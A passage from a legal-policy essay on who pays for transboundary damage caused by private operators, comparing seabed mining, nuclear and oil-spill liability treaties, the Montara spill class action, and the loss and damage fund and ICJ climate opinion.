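The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and puts its minerals under the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of the convention's member states. A private company can mine there only if it has a contract with the Authority and a member state sponsors it. The sponsor must be the company's state of nationality or a state whose nationals effectively control the company. If several states qualify, more than one may have to sponsor it.

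Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 10,000 people, sponsored an application in 2008. It later told the Authority that it couldn't afford the legal risk if an accident cost more than the company could pay. It proposed that the Authority ask for a legal opinion on what sponsors owe. In 2010 the Authority's Council put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The Chamber gave a unanimous advisory opinion on 1 February 2011.

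The Chamber first held that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence to make sure that the company complies with its contract and the convention. The state must pass and enforce laws to do this, because a private contract between the state and the company is not enough. It also has duties of its own, such as taking precautions when the science is uncertain and making sure that victims can seek compensation in its courts. Developing states generally have the same duties, because the Chamber feared that companies would otherwise register in whichever country had the weakest rules, as shipowners do with flags of convenience.

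The Chamber followed article 139 of the convention, under which a sponsor is liable for damage caused by its failure to carry out its own responsibilities. A company's misconduct does not by itself make the sponsor liable. The claimant has to show that the sponsor failed in a duty and that this failure caused damage, and the Chamber refused to presume causation. A sponsor that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable for damage the company causes.

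Some participants had argued that the sponsor should cover whatever the company could not pay. The Chamber rejected this too, because it found that the text did not allow for residual state liability. It acknowledged that some damage would go uncompensated if the company couldn't pay for it and the sponsor had been careful. The Chamber suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund to cover such damage.

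The Chamber also considered whether general international law could fill the gap in the convention. It observed that the ILC's work on acts that international law does not prohibit had not yet produced rules making states liable for lawful acts, and the ILC's failure to agree on such a rule became a reason for the Chamber not to apply one.

The earlier figures show how much the two fields differ. Suppose a private mining operation causes $800 million in damage to a foreign fishery, and the company can pay $200 million.

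| Case | What the company or its insurer pays | What the state pays | What the victims don't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private launch, careful state | $200 million | $600 million | Nothing |
| Private mining, careful sponsor | $200 million | Nothing | $600 million |
| Private mining, sponsor whose failure caused the damage | $200 million | $600 million | Nothing |

One argument for the Chamber's rule supports a compensation fund better than it supports leaving the loss with the fishermen, who are as likely as anyone to live in a poor country. A state like Nauru could never pay $600 million, so residual liability would have given victims a claim worth very little. It would also have discouraged poor countries from sponsoring anyone. Only rich states could then have afforded to sponsor, even though the convention treats the Area's minerals as the common heritage of mankind.

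The rule also protects rich sponsors more than it needs to. The Chamber applied the same standard to all sponsors, so a government that could easily pay the $600 million is no more liable for it than Nauru is.

### Mexico's proposal and the American licences

The Authority took up the idea of a fund in its 2019 draft regulations for commercial mining. The environmental compensation fund would pay to prevent or repair damage to the Area when nobody could recover the costs from the company or its sponsor. Companies would supply much of the money through fees and penalties. As drafted, the fund was for damage to the international seabed, so it offered little to a coastal state whose own waters were damaged.

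The Authority also helped to set up a group of legal experts on liability for seabed mining. The group's work led to a book, Craik, Davenport and Mackenzie's *Liability for Environmental Harm to the Global Commons*, which takes up the further question of who has the right to claim when a mine damages seabed that belongs to no state. The Chamber had suggested that the Authority, coastal states and others who use the sea might have that right.

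Mexico proposed a different way to fill the gap. When the Sixth Committee returned to the ILC's 2001 and 2006 texts in October 2022, the Mexican delegate asked governments to treat seabed mining as a hazardous activity and to make liability for it unlimited, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2023). She was concerned with harm that mining in the Area causes within a country's jurisdiction. She also wanted contractors to share liability with their holding companies, so that victims could claim against the parent company if the contractor ran out of money.

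The proposal addresses a real weakness, because a parent company can easily keep a subsidiary's assets small. The company that Nauru sponsors is a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Under Mexico's plan, victims could reach the assets of the whole group, so in the example they would recover the missing $600 million if the parent had it. But a mining group with no revenue from mining might not have much money, even if its liability is unlimited. The plan also leaves the sponsoring state's liability as the Chamber defined it. Even Mexico, which had pressed the ILC for stronger rules since the 1990s, was asking companies rather than states to pay.

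At the same meeting the American delegate strongly favoured keeping the ILC's texts non-binding. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, saw little to gain from turning them into a convention. Canada had told the Soviet Union in 1979 that absolute liability was already a general principle of law.

The Authority's rules were already late by then. In June 2021 Nauru had used a clause that gave the Council two years to finish them, but the Council missed the July 2023 deadline. Its July 2025 session also ended without mining regulations, and about forty governments wanted a pause, a moratorium or a ban. The proposed fund was therefore still a draft at the start of 2026, and nobody had agreed how much money it should hold.

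The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 statute allows it to license American companies to mine the international seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up this licensing, and within days The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the agency in charge, issued a rule that lets companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company filed a combined application the same month.

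A mine with only an American permit would have no sponsoring state in the convention's sense. The United States would have no treaty obligation under Article 139, and the operator would owe the Authority no contributions to a compensation fund. A country whose fishery was damaged could sue the company or try to prove that American regulators had failed in the general duty of due diligence. If a rocket launched from Florida had done the same damage, that country would need to prove only that the rocket had caused it.

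## Nuclear power and oil shipping: operator liability backed by funds

For nuclear power and oil tankers, governments agreed on a rule between the space rule and the seabed rule. The company pays first, up to a fixed limit. A fund or a government then adds more, up to a second limit, and the treaties don't require anyone to pay for damage above that. The nuclear treaties are more relevant to state liability because governments promised to provide some of the money themselves.

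### Who pays after a nuclear accident

Several nuclear liability treaties coexist, with different members. The timeline in the *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) from WNTI, an industry body, begins with the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments linked the two with a joint protocol, revised both, and in 1997 added the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC). All of these treaties have much the same basic rules.

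The most distinctive rule is channelling, which directs every claim to the reactor's operator. Suppose a cooling pump fails and causes an accident because its foreign manufacturer used bad steel. The victims can claim compensation from the power company without proving fault, but they cannot sue the manufacturer. Channelling spares them from working out which of a hundred suppliers caused the accident, and only one company has to insure against their claims, but it also protects the supplier that was to blame.

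The nuclear treaties also give one country's courts exclusive jurisdiction, normally those of the country where the accident happened. The ILC's 2006 principles only recommend that states open their courts to foreign victims, and don't bar victims from suing elsewhere. Using a single court makes sense when the money is limited, because that court can divide it fairly. But a farmer whose land is contaminated by an accident abroad normally has to sue in the country whose industry caused the damage.

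These restrictions bind only countries that have joined the same treaty or linked ones. Victims elsewhere may be able to sue at home, or sue the pump manufacturer. The British government calls such lawsuits "unchanneled claims" and wants fewer of them, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). A country without reactors might reasonably prefer to keep these lawsuits available to its residents. Austria and Luxembourg signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

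The operator's liability is normally capped, and the revised Paris Convention requires a cap of at least €700 million, according to the OECD NEA's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). Governments agreed on the revision in 2004, but it took effect only on 1 January 2022. Britain raised its operators' cap that day from £140 million to €700 million (then about £585 million), according to a legal note co-written by Rufus Dobson.

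The operator must also hold insurance or other financial security. If that cannot cover the claims, the state where the reactor stands has residual liability for the shortfall, up to the operator's limit, even if its inspectors did everything right. For example, if the insurer can pay only €500 million of the €700 million and the operator has nothing left, the government pays the other €200 million.

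Most parties to the Paris Convention have promised more than this. Under the Brussels Supplementary Convention, public funds bring the total up to €1.5 billion. In the 2004 *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party Liability In The Field Of Nuclear Energy*, the parties "undertake that compensation" shall be provided up to that amount. When Matheson warned the ILC against the word "shall" two years later, some of the same governments had already accepted it in the Protocol, but only for one industry and up to a fixed amount.

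Suppose a reactor accident causes €20 billion of damage, the same amount as in the chemical plant example, and the operator's liability is capped at the minimum.

| Layer | Amount | Who must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and its insurer | €700 million | The operator, with the state covering any shortfall |
| Brussels convention | €800 million | Governments |
| Remainder | €18.5 billion | Nobody, under these treaties |

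The victims would recover 7.5 percent of their losses, and governments would have supplied more than half of that. Governments would owe far less than under the space treaties, but more than under the 2006 principles. So states have sometimes accepted a binding duty to pay for accidents at private companies. They could calculate the amount beforehand, and it is small compared with the damage a very bad accident could do.

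Some countries set higher limits on their operators' liability, or no limit at all. Operators there would legally owe more of the remainder, but a power company that has just lost a reactor may not be able to pay much of it.

### The 1997 convention and its pool

The CSC offers countries outside western Europe a similar arrangement. Each member first makes a minimum sum available under its own law. Once that runs out, all members contribute to a pool of public money for the victims. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, about 90 percent of the contributions depend on countries' reactor capacity, and the rest on their UN assessment rates, which roughly reflect their wealth. The size of the pool therefore depends on which countries have joined.

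Governments were slow to join. They adopted the convention in September 1997, but it entered into force only in April 2015, according to the OECD NEA (2020). At the start of 2026 it had 12 parties: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom was the newest, and its government's *Notice of commencement* (2026) presents accession as a way to increase compensation and give investors and the nuclear supply chain more confidence. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed that Lithuania and Poland also take part, according to the legislative tracker BILL (*Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment*, 2026).

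On 13 January 2026 the members adopted an amendment under which countries with no reactors would pay nothing into the pool. The existing formula exempts only the poorest of these countries. The change would reduce the pool by only about £4,000, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero expects it to remove a barrier for countries that might otherwise stay out.

A country without reactors could then claim from a fund it does not finance. In exchange, it could no longer sue suppliers, or sue in its own courts after an accident abroad. That may still be a good bargain, since a judgment against a bankrupt foreign power company is worth little. But the amendment takes effect only when every member has ratified it, so a delay in any one parliament holds it up.

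### India's new law

In December 2025 India replaced its nuclear liability law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act, which lets private companies run nuclear plants and keeps the government's duty to pay for accidents beyond the operator's limit. Until then only government bodies and government companies could run plants, so the state had arguably promised to pay only for its own accidents. The same point can fairly be made about the space treaties. The new law is therefore a useful test of how far a government will go in covering accidents at private plants.

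The operator is liable even without fault, except in cases such as certain natural disasters. Its liability was previously capped at 1,500 crore rupees (15 billion) for any reactor of 10 megawatts or more. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary*, the new limits range from 100 crore to 3,000 crore rupees, depending on the plant's capacity. Total liability per accident is capped at 300 million special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit of account based on several major currencies. The Federal's *SHANTI Bill 2025 opens India’s nuclear sector to private participation* converts this to about $410 million, or 4,000 crore rupees, and notes that taxpayers cover damage above the operator's limit, up to that ceiling.

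If the damage from an accident reached the compensation ceiling, the operator of one of the largest plants would pay about $310 million and the government about $100 million. An operator in the lowest tier would pay about $10 million and the government about $400 million. The low tiers therefore amount to free insurance from the state, although small installations will probably have smaller accidents.

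A $20 billion accident would cost almost fifty times the ceiling. India has belonged to the CSC since 2016, so the other members would contribute some money from the pool. The government can also raise the ceiling, according to Energetica India's *India's SHANTI Act*. Neither the pool nor that power gives victims a claim to full compensation.

The most disputed change concerns suppliers. Under the 2010 law, an operator that had paid victims could recover the money from a company that had supplied defective equipment. That right partly undid channelling, because the manufacturer could still end up paying. *Back in Play*, from the American think tank CSIS, says foreign vendors considered the risk commercially unviable. An insurance pool set up in 2015 did not persuade them. The new law removes the right, so operators can now recover from a supplier only if their contract says so or if someone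 caused the accident intentionally.

India's Shanti Act makes reactors easier to build, but it also removes one of the suppliers' reasons to be careful. The title of Sharma (2026), *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*, reflects both effects. India could have kept the old rule and continued without most foreign vendors, as it had for fifteen years.

The new act is an improvement for people in neighbouring countries because it covers damage abroad, subject to certain conditions. The 2010 act covered only damage in India or in places under Indian jurisdiction, so the government's promise to pay the excess would not have helped a farmer in Bangladesh.

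The details were still open in late summer 2026. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reported that the government published draft rules on 14 August and took comments until 4 September. Under the draft, operators would have to hold insurance or other financial security, and experts would review the liability limits every five years, according to The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026). Regular reviews matter because inflation erodes a fixed limit, and the old Indian limit had stood for fifteen years.

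### Oil spills and the importers' fund

Governments have arranged for others to pay for oil tanker spills. The shipowner is strictly liable, must carry insurance, and can normally limit its liability to an amount based on the ship's tonnage (International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, 2025). If the shipowner's money is not enough, victims receive more from the 1992 Fund, the main one of these intergovernmental funds.

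Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil a year in a member state must contribute to the 1992 Fund. A refinery in Japan may therefore help pay for a spill in Spain, although it had nothing to do with the ship. The shipowner and the 1992 Fund together pay at most 203 million SDRs per spill (about $275 million). An optional Supplementary Fund raises this limit to 750 million SDRs (about $1 billion).

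The flag state, where the ship is registered, pays nothing, however badly it inspected the ship. Governments take on a small duty to the Supplementary Fund, which treats every member state as receiving at least a million tonnes of oil a year. According to the IOPC Funds' explanation of contributions, the state is responsible for contributions up to that amount. This is very different from paying for spills by its own ships, because the money goes to victims in any member state.

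Far more states have joined this arrangement than the nuclear conventions. The IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026) lists 122 members of the 1992 Fund and 33 of the Supplementary Fund at the start of 2026. The Solomon Islands were due to join both on 27 November. The United States is only an observer, and China applies the 1992 Fund Convention only in Hong Kong.

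#### The *Prestige*

The *Prestige*, a tanker registered in the Bahamas, broke up and sank off Spain in November 2002. About 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil escaped and polluted the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. The Spanish Supreme Court set the amount of damage in December 2018 and the figures were later corrected twice. A note by the IOPC Funds (2019) gives the corrected amounts.

| Item | Millions of euros |
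|---|---|
| Pollution damage | 885.0 |
| Purely environmental and moral damage | 554.1 |
| Total award | 1,439.1 |
| Shipowner's limit, paid by its insurer | 22.8 |
| Available from the 1992 Fund | 148.7 |
| Award not covered by these two layers | 1,267.6 |

The two layers together came to about 12 percent of the award. The fund does not cover purely environmental or moral damage, but even for pollution damage alone, the two layers came to only 19 percent. The fund's provisional rate for claimants in the Spanish case was lower, at 15.22 percent. Most of the loss fell on the Spanish state, which had been awarded €1,357 million.

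Spain tried to recover the rest from the insurer, the London P&I Club. Spain's Supreme Court held in 2016 that the shipowner could not limit its liability and that the insurer was liable up to the policy limit of $1 billion. A Spanish court later ruled that the insurer owed about €855 million. But under the policy's "pay to be paid" clause, the insurer owed outsiders nothing until the shipowner had paid them. The policy also required all disputes to go to arbitration in London. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the Spanish judgment, according to the law firm Travers Smith.

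The insurer then sought damages from the two governments for having sued it in Spain. The UK Supreme Court had to decide whether an arbitrator can order a state to pay compensation for breaking a duty to arbitrate, according to its case page for *The Kingdom of Spain and another (Respondents) v The London Steam-Ship Owners'*. On 28 October 2026, nearly 24 years after the spill, the court sided with the insurer, according to Law360's *Top UK Court Revives Insurer's Damages Bid In Oil Spill Dispute*. González (2026) reported in *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige* that Spain, whose coast was polluted, can no longer collect the €855 million and may have to compensate the polluter's insurer, though nobody has yet set the amount.

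France and Spain also sued the American Bureau of Shipping, the private body that had inspected the ship. Spain lost in the United States because it could not show that the inspectors had been reckless. In France the bureau argued that it shared the sovereign immunity of the Bahamas. France's highest civil court rejected this in 2019 because the bureau had carried out the disputed inspections under a private contract with the shipowner. The court accepted that work done on behalf of the Bahamas would have been immune. The same immunity is therefore likely to block a victim who sues a careless flag state in an ordinary court.

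Governments created the Supplementary Fund in May 2003, six months after the *Prestige* sank. Its limit is roughly equal to the pollution damage from that spill, so victims of a similar spill in a member state today could have most of their pollution losses covered. The fund does not apply retroactively, so it did not compensate victims in Galicia.

#### Smaller spills

The record is better for smaller spills. In February 2024 a barge called the *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago, and some of its oil drifted to Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The barge had no insurer and no known flag, and investigators have not established who owned it. Angola arrested the tug involved, but it escaped six months later. The 1992 Fund had nevertheless paid nearly 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (about US$6.5 million) by the end of 2025, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).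 Claims then stood at $48.5 million, and many had not yet been assessed.

Without the fund, the people of Tobago would have had nobody to sue. Operator liability alone does not help victims when the operator has disappeared, and they cannot bring a claim against the flag state when nobody knows which state that is.

A spill in Singapore in June 2024 shows how the fund handles cross-border harm. Oil from the tanker *Marine Honour* reached the coast of Malaysia, and 137 Malaysian fishermen applied for compensation at the same claims office as other claimants. They could do this without suing in Singapore and without Malaysia accusing Singapore of wrongdoing. The fund's experts visited their villages in December 2025 to assess the losses.

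The main danger to the system is the growing "dark fleet" of tankers that sail without proper insurance, often to avoid sanctions. When one of them spills oil, oil importers pay the shipowner's share of the costs, even though they had no say in which ships their competitors hired. Importers have tolerated this so far, perhaps because their contributions are small when spread over so much oil.

### Treaties that few states ratified

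Governments have written other liability treaties but mostly not ratified them. The 1999 Basel liability protocol, which covers exports of hazardous waste, took six years to negotiate. It needs 20 ratifications to enter into force, and SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme, counted 12 in an undated document written after 2019. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage resulting from Transboundary Movements* shows no date of entry into force for any party.

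Few states ratified the Lugano Convention of 1993 or the Kiev Protocol of 2003 either. Lugano covered dangerous activities in general, and Kiev covered industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes, such as the solvent spill in the earlier example.

Governments evidently hesitate over operator liability as well as state liability, so fear of having to pay doesn't seem enough to explain why they refused these treaties. The Basel protocol puts liability on the companies that handle the waste, not on governments. The disposer becomes liable once it takes possession, according to the summary in ECOLEX's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage resulting from Transboundary Movements*. The protocol creates no fund of its own. If the compensation falls short, Article 15 allows extra measures through existing mechanisms.

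This may be partly because the exporting countries had little to gain. Botswana, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Ghana joined the protocol. Denmark, Finland and France signed it in December 2000, but the Dutch list shows no ratification by any of them. A rich country that ratified would expose its own waste companies to claims that would mostly benefit people elsewhere. The nuclear treaties also expose companies to claims, but they limit the industry's liability and protect suppliers. An oil-importing country that joins the 1992 Fund gets protection for its own coast.

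A liability treaty can work with few members if they include the countries where the companies creating the risk operate, so the number of ratifications can mislead. The CSC had 12 parties in January 2026, the same number that SPREP counted for the Basel protocol, but the CSC's parties include the United States, Japan, Canada and India, which all have large nuclear industries.

Having a fund does not guarantee quick ratification either. The 2010 convention on hazardous and noxious substances would do for chemical cargoes roughly what the oil conventions do for oil. It had only 12 contracting states in April 2026, after four joined together, according to Maritime Professional's *Hazardous Cargo Compensation Regime Close to Entry into Force* (2026). The director of the IOPC Funds expects it to enter into force in 2027. One practical difficulty is that billing requires a count of the cargo,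 and many kinds of chemicals are harder to count than crude oil. The funds' staff spent much of 2025 building a system for reporting the cargo.

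## The Montara oil spill and climate change: payment without state liability

The oil conventions cover spills from tankers, and no liability treaty applied when the Montara well, on an offshore platform in the Timor Sea, blew out on 21 August 2009. The well was in waters under Australian jurisdiction, and its operator, PTTEP Australasia, was an Australian subsidiary of the Thai oil company PTTEP. Thousands of people grew seaweed for a living about 250 kilometres away, on the Indonesian coast around Rote and Kupang.

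The company had capped the well with untested, deficient barriers, and oil and gas escaped for 74 days, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. The farmers saw oil arrive and their crops die.

### A careless regulator

An Australian commission of inquiry reported on the blowout in 2010. It found widespread and systemic failures at the company and criticised the Northern Territory's resources department, which regulated the well on the national government's behalf. The department had approved a drilling programme that fell short of sensible oilfield practice, and it checked so little that it had hardly any chance of noticing the company's mistakes. The commission also noted evidence that oil had entered Indonesian and East Timorese waters to a significant degree.

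Indonesia therefore had an official Australian report criticising Australia's own regulator, evidence that affected states rarely get. Under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, a regional government department's conduct counts as the state's own. Both countries also belong to the Law of the Sea Convention, which requires states to keep activities under their control from polluting their neighbours and allows one member to take another to arbitration. Indonesia would still have had to prove that the department's failings caused the damage, but it could have argued that Australia had breached its duty of due diligence without relying on a theory of liability for blameless accidents.

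Indonesia never brought that claim. It directed its demands at the company, suing it in Jakarta in 2017 for about $2 billion. It withdrew the case the next year. Australia treated compensation as a matter between Indonesia and the company. An Australian court had fined PTTEP Australasia A$510,000 in 2012, but none of that money was for the farmers.

In 2010 Indonesia tried to change the law for future spills by asking the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, to start work on a treaty covering pollution from offshore platforms. The agency's legal committee concluded in 2012 that there was no compelling need for one, but offered to develop guidance for bilateral and regional agreements. Governments didn't want such a treaty even though it could have put all the liability on oil companies, as the Basel protocol did with waste companies.

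### What the farmers had to prove

In August 2016 Daniel Sanda, a seaweed farmer from Rote, sued PTTEP Australasia in the Federal Court of Australia on behalf of about 15,500 farmers from 81 villages. Australian law let foreigners sue an Australian company in its home courts, as the ILC's principle of equal access recommends. The farmers claimed negligence, so they had to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it had been careless, that its oil had reached their coast, and that the oil had killed their seaweed.

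According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Federal Court finds offshore oil field operator liable in negligence*, the company conceded that it had been negligent in sealing and operating the well. But it denied that the oil had reached the farms, or that the oil could have harmed the seaweed even if it had.

Australia's response to the spill had concentrated on Australian territory, and nobody had systematically tested the water or beaches on the Indonesian side. The farmers therefore had little scientific evidence and had to rely on their memories of events ten years earlier. The company refused to let the court hear them in Indonesia, so farmers from about 30 villages, few of whom had ever left their region, got passports and flew to Sydney to testify through interpreters.

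The company called no eyewitnesses, although it had helped run the clean-up. It relied on experts, mainly one whose computer model suggested that the oil could not have reached the coast. Nobody had asked him to consider what the farmers had seen. In March 2021 Justice David Yates preferred the farmers' evidence. He held that a model's predictions did not take precedence over people's observations, and found no plausible explanation other than the oil for the sudden loss of so much seaweed.

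Sanda had calculated his losses at 739 million rupiah, about A$67,000. Because there were no written records of his harvests, the judge had to estimate them, and awarded him about A$22,000 plus interest.

Strict liability would have spared the farmers the argument over the duty of care, but they would still have had to prove causation, which took up most of the case. Nobody had taken samples in 2009, and this was a bigger obstacle at Montara than proving fault, which participants in the ILC's debates often described as victims' main obstacle. If Australia had been liable to Indonesia regardless of fault, Indonesian officials would have had a strong reason to take samples.

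### Thirteen years to a settlement

The judgment decided only Sanda's own losses and the issues he shared with the other farmers. The company appealed, and after a mediation in September 2022 it agreed to pay A$192.5 million to end all the claims. It did not admit liability, according to *Montara oil spill class action* by Maurice Blackburn, the farmers' lawyers.

| Event | Date | Time since the blowout |
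|---|---|---|
| Farmers file the class action | August 2016 | 7 years |
| Judgment for Sanda | March 2021 | 11 years, 7 months |
| Settlement | November 2022 | 13 years, 3 months |
| Court approves the total | February 2023 | 13 years, 6 months |

The farmers could receive nothing from the settlement until the court had approved it. Even Sanda's damages had been sitting in trust.

Michael Lee, the judge who approved the deal, considered the total generous. He wrote in the Federal Court of Australia's *Sanda v PTTEP Australasia (Ashmore Cartier) Pty Ltd (Settlement Approval)* (2023) that it probably exceeded the value of the remaining claims and all the costs, as calculated by the method Yates had used for Sanda. Without a settlement, more than 15,000 farmers might each have had to prove their own losses.

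But the money also had to pay for the lawsuit. Harbour, a British firm, had financed the case in return for 40 percent of the proceeds, and cut its share to 30 percent to get the settlement approved. Sanda himself objected to his lawyers' fees. Caulfield (2023) reported in *Montara oil spill class action firm, funder score half of $192.5M settlement* that the deductions took half the farmers' money. That works out to an average of roughly A$6,200 each, down from A$12,400.

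Still, this is one of the better outcomes on record. The victims of the Ixtoc blowout recovered about 1 percent of the estimated losses. The seaweed farmers did better because they had a solvent defendant, a court that would hear their case and an investor willing to pay for more than six years of litigation. PTTEP Australasia's parent was worth about US$22 billion, so a rule of residual state liability would have cost Australia nothing. If the operator had been a small company with one well and no insurance, the farmers would have collected very little from the same judgment.

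### Ex gratia payments

Governments can settle a claim without admitting liability by making an ex gratia payment. The government pays, usually in return for an end to the claim, and states in the accompanying note or agreement that it has no legal duty to do so.

The wording matters because a practice becomes customary law only if states accept it as binding, and a government that pays while denying any duty to do so makes clear that it does not accept it as such. Even many such payments could therefore leave the law unchanged, which is much of why governments find them attractive.

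In July 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the two governments settled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million ex gratia to the families of the 248 Iranian victims. Iran dropped its case, so the court never ruled on whether the United States owed anything.

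As with Cosmos 954 and the 1954 nuclear test, the paying government had caused the harm itself. Ex gratia payments for harm by private companies are harder to find, and Liberia's 1971 offer to the Japanese fishermen is an unusual example. A government can easily tell victims to sue the company instead, as Australia in effect did.

Victims may well get money sooner through voluntary payments than through a court, but they can't rely on them. The payer decides whether to pay, and the amount depends more on diplomacy than on the damage.

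### The Paris clause and the loss and damage fund

Governments agreed on a disclaimer of liability for climate change before anyone had paid. In 1991, during negotiations on the first climate treaty, Vanuatu proposed on behalf of small island states that industrialised countries finance an insurance pool for losses from rising seas, but the 1992 treaty did not include one.

Governments returned to the question under the name "loss and damage", meaning harm that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to. In Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, they recognised the importance of dealing with it. The United States would not accept the article without protection against legal claims, so governments specified in the decision adopting the agreement that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

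The paragraph prevents a country from basing a claim on Article 8, but not on other rules of international law. Several Pacific states declared when they joined the agreement that they were not giving up any rights under the law of state responsibility.

Governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund in 2022 and settled its terms a year later. They based it on cooperation and again ruled out liability and compensation. Contributions are voluntary, so a government breaks no obligation by giving little or nothing. The United States pledged $17.5 million in 2023 and left the fund's board in 2025.

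At the start of 2026, governments had pledged roughly $800 million to the loss and damage fund and paid in about half of it. The fund had not yet paid out any grants. It had opened its first call for proposals in November 2025, offering $250 million in grants of $5 million to $20 million each. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino have estimated that loss and damage in developing countries will reach $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The pledges would cover less than 0.3 percent of the lower annual figure.

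Unlike the oil funds, the climate fund relies on voluntary contributions and gives victims no right to money. It is closer to an ex gratia payment that many governments make in advance.

### The court's opinion of July 2025

Vulnerable states also turned to the courts. In 2023 Vanuatu persuaded the General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate, and what legal consequences they face if they significantly harm it. Ninety-six states took part in the hearings, a record for the court.

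The main dispute was over which law applied. Some high-emitting states argued that the climate treaties took precedence over other rules on what states must do and what happens if they fail to do it. This would have helped them greatly, because the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own emissions target and contains no rule on reparation. Vanuatu and its allies replied that the general duty to prevent harm, human rights law and the ordinary rules of state responsibility applied as well.

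The court unanimously sided with the vulnerable states on this point, as IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports. It also held that states owe the international community as a whole the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, according to *A landmark climate verdict*, a note by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A state can therefore object to another's breach even if it has suffered no special harm itself.

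Private companies produce much of the world's emissions, so the court had to explain how a state could be responsible for them. It treated the state's own failure to regulate, rather than the emissions themselves, as the wrongful act. The passages quoted in HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world* give the examples of granting licences to explore for fossil fuels, subsidising fossil fuels, and failing to pass the laws needed to limit private emissions. A state can be in breach even before anyone proves harm.

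The International Court of Justice (ICJ) said little about what companies themselves owe. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* finds the court's opinion underwhelming compared with one from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, because the ICJ did not suggest that companies have climate obligations of their own.

A state in breach may owe full reparation, including compensation. But the claimant must prove that the breach caused its loss, under the test the court applied to Nicaragua's damage to Costa Rican wetland. The court thought it scientifically possible to determine each country's share of past and present emissions, but it set no formula for converting that share into compensation.

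Suppose that rising seas have done $500 million of damage to an island, and that a tribunal divides the cost among countries by their share of emissions. Under a rule of state liability, a country that produced 2 percent of the world's emissions would owe $10 million. Under the court's approach, it would owe only for the emissions that careful regulation would have avoided. If those were a quarter of its total, it would owe $2.5 million, and if it had regulated as carefully as the law required, it would owe nothing.

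### What governments did next

The opinion is not binding, so Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly for a follow-up resolution. Its first draft included an International Register of Damage to record evidence of harm from climate change. According to the Pacific news agency PINA, the United States strongly opposed the register and has long feared legal liability for its emissions. Vanuatu dropped the register from the draft. Its climate minister told Mathieson (2026), in *Vanuatu takes stand on UN climate change resolution*, that the United States had also asked for the whole resolution to be withdrawn.

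A register would not have made anyone pay, but it could have preserved the kind of evidence the seaweed farmers lacked. Governments that expected to be sued evidently understood the register's value.

On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted the rest by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The resolution calls on states to comply with their obligations and asks the Secretary-General for a report in 2027 on how to advance compliance.

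Support was narrower than the vote suggests. UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), a transcript of that day's debate, shows that several governments voted yes and then qualified their support. Australia said it did not agree with every element of the opinion. Canada thought customary law on climate change was not yet fully developed. The European Union insisted that the Secretary-General's report must not create new mechanisms or determine any state's responsibility. By contrast, Fiji, speaking for small island states in the Pacific, said that states in breach owe full reparation.

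A second transcript, UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), records further explanations from 4 June. Israel warned that the text could be read as accepting "broad tortious liability". The United Kingdom, which had co-sponsored the request for the opinion, still had reservations about applying customary law to the climate.

Indonesia's statement is the most striking because the Montara oil had reached its waters. It voted for the resolution but said that the references to state responsibility must not imply "automatic liability or compensation", and that a claimant still had to prove a clear causal link. Timor-Leste, whose waters the oil had also reached, had made much the same point about causation in May. Both countries are vulnerable to climate change but also produce fossil fuels, so their governments have reason to worry about claims against themselves.

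The opinion has made it harder for governments to argue that they bear no responsibility for private emissions, or that the climate treaties exempt them from the ordinary rules on reparation. This may matter a good deal for climate change because the harm, like that from the Trail fumes, is well known and continuing, so few governments could claim that it took them by surprise.

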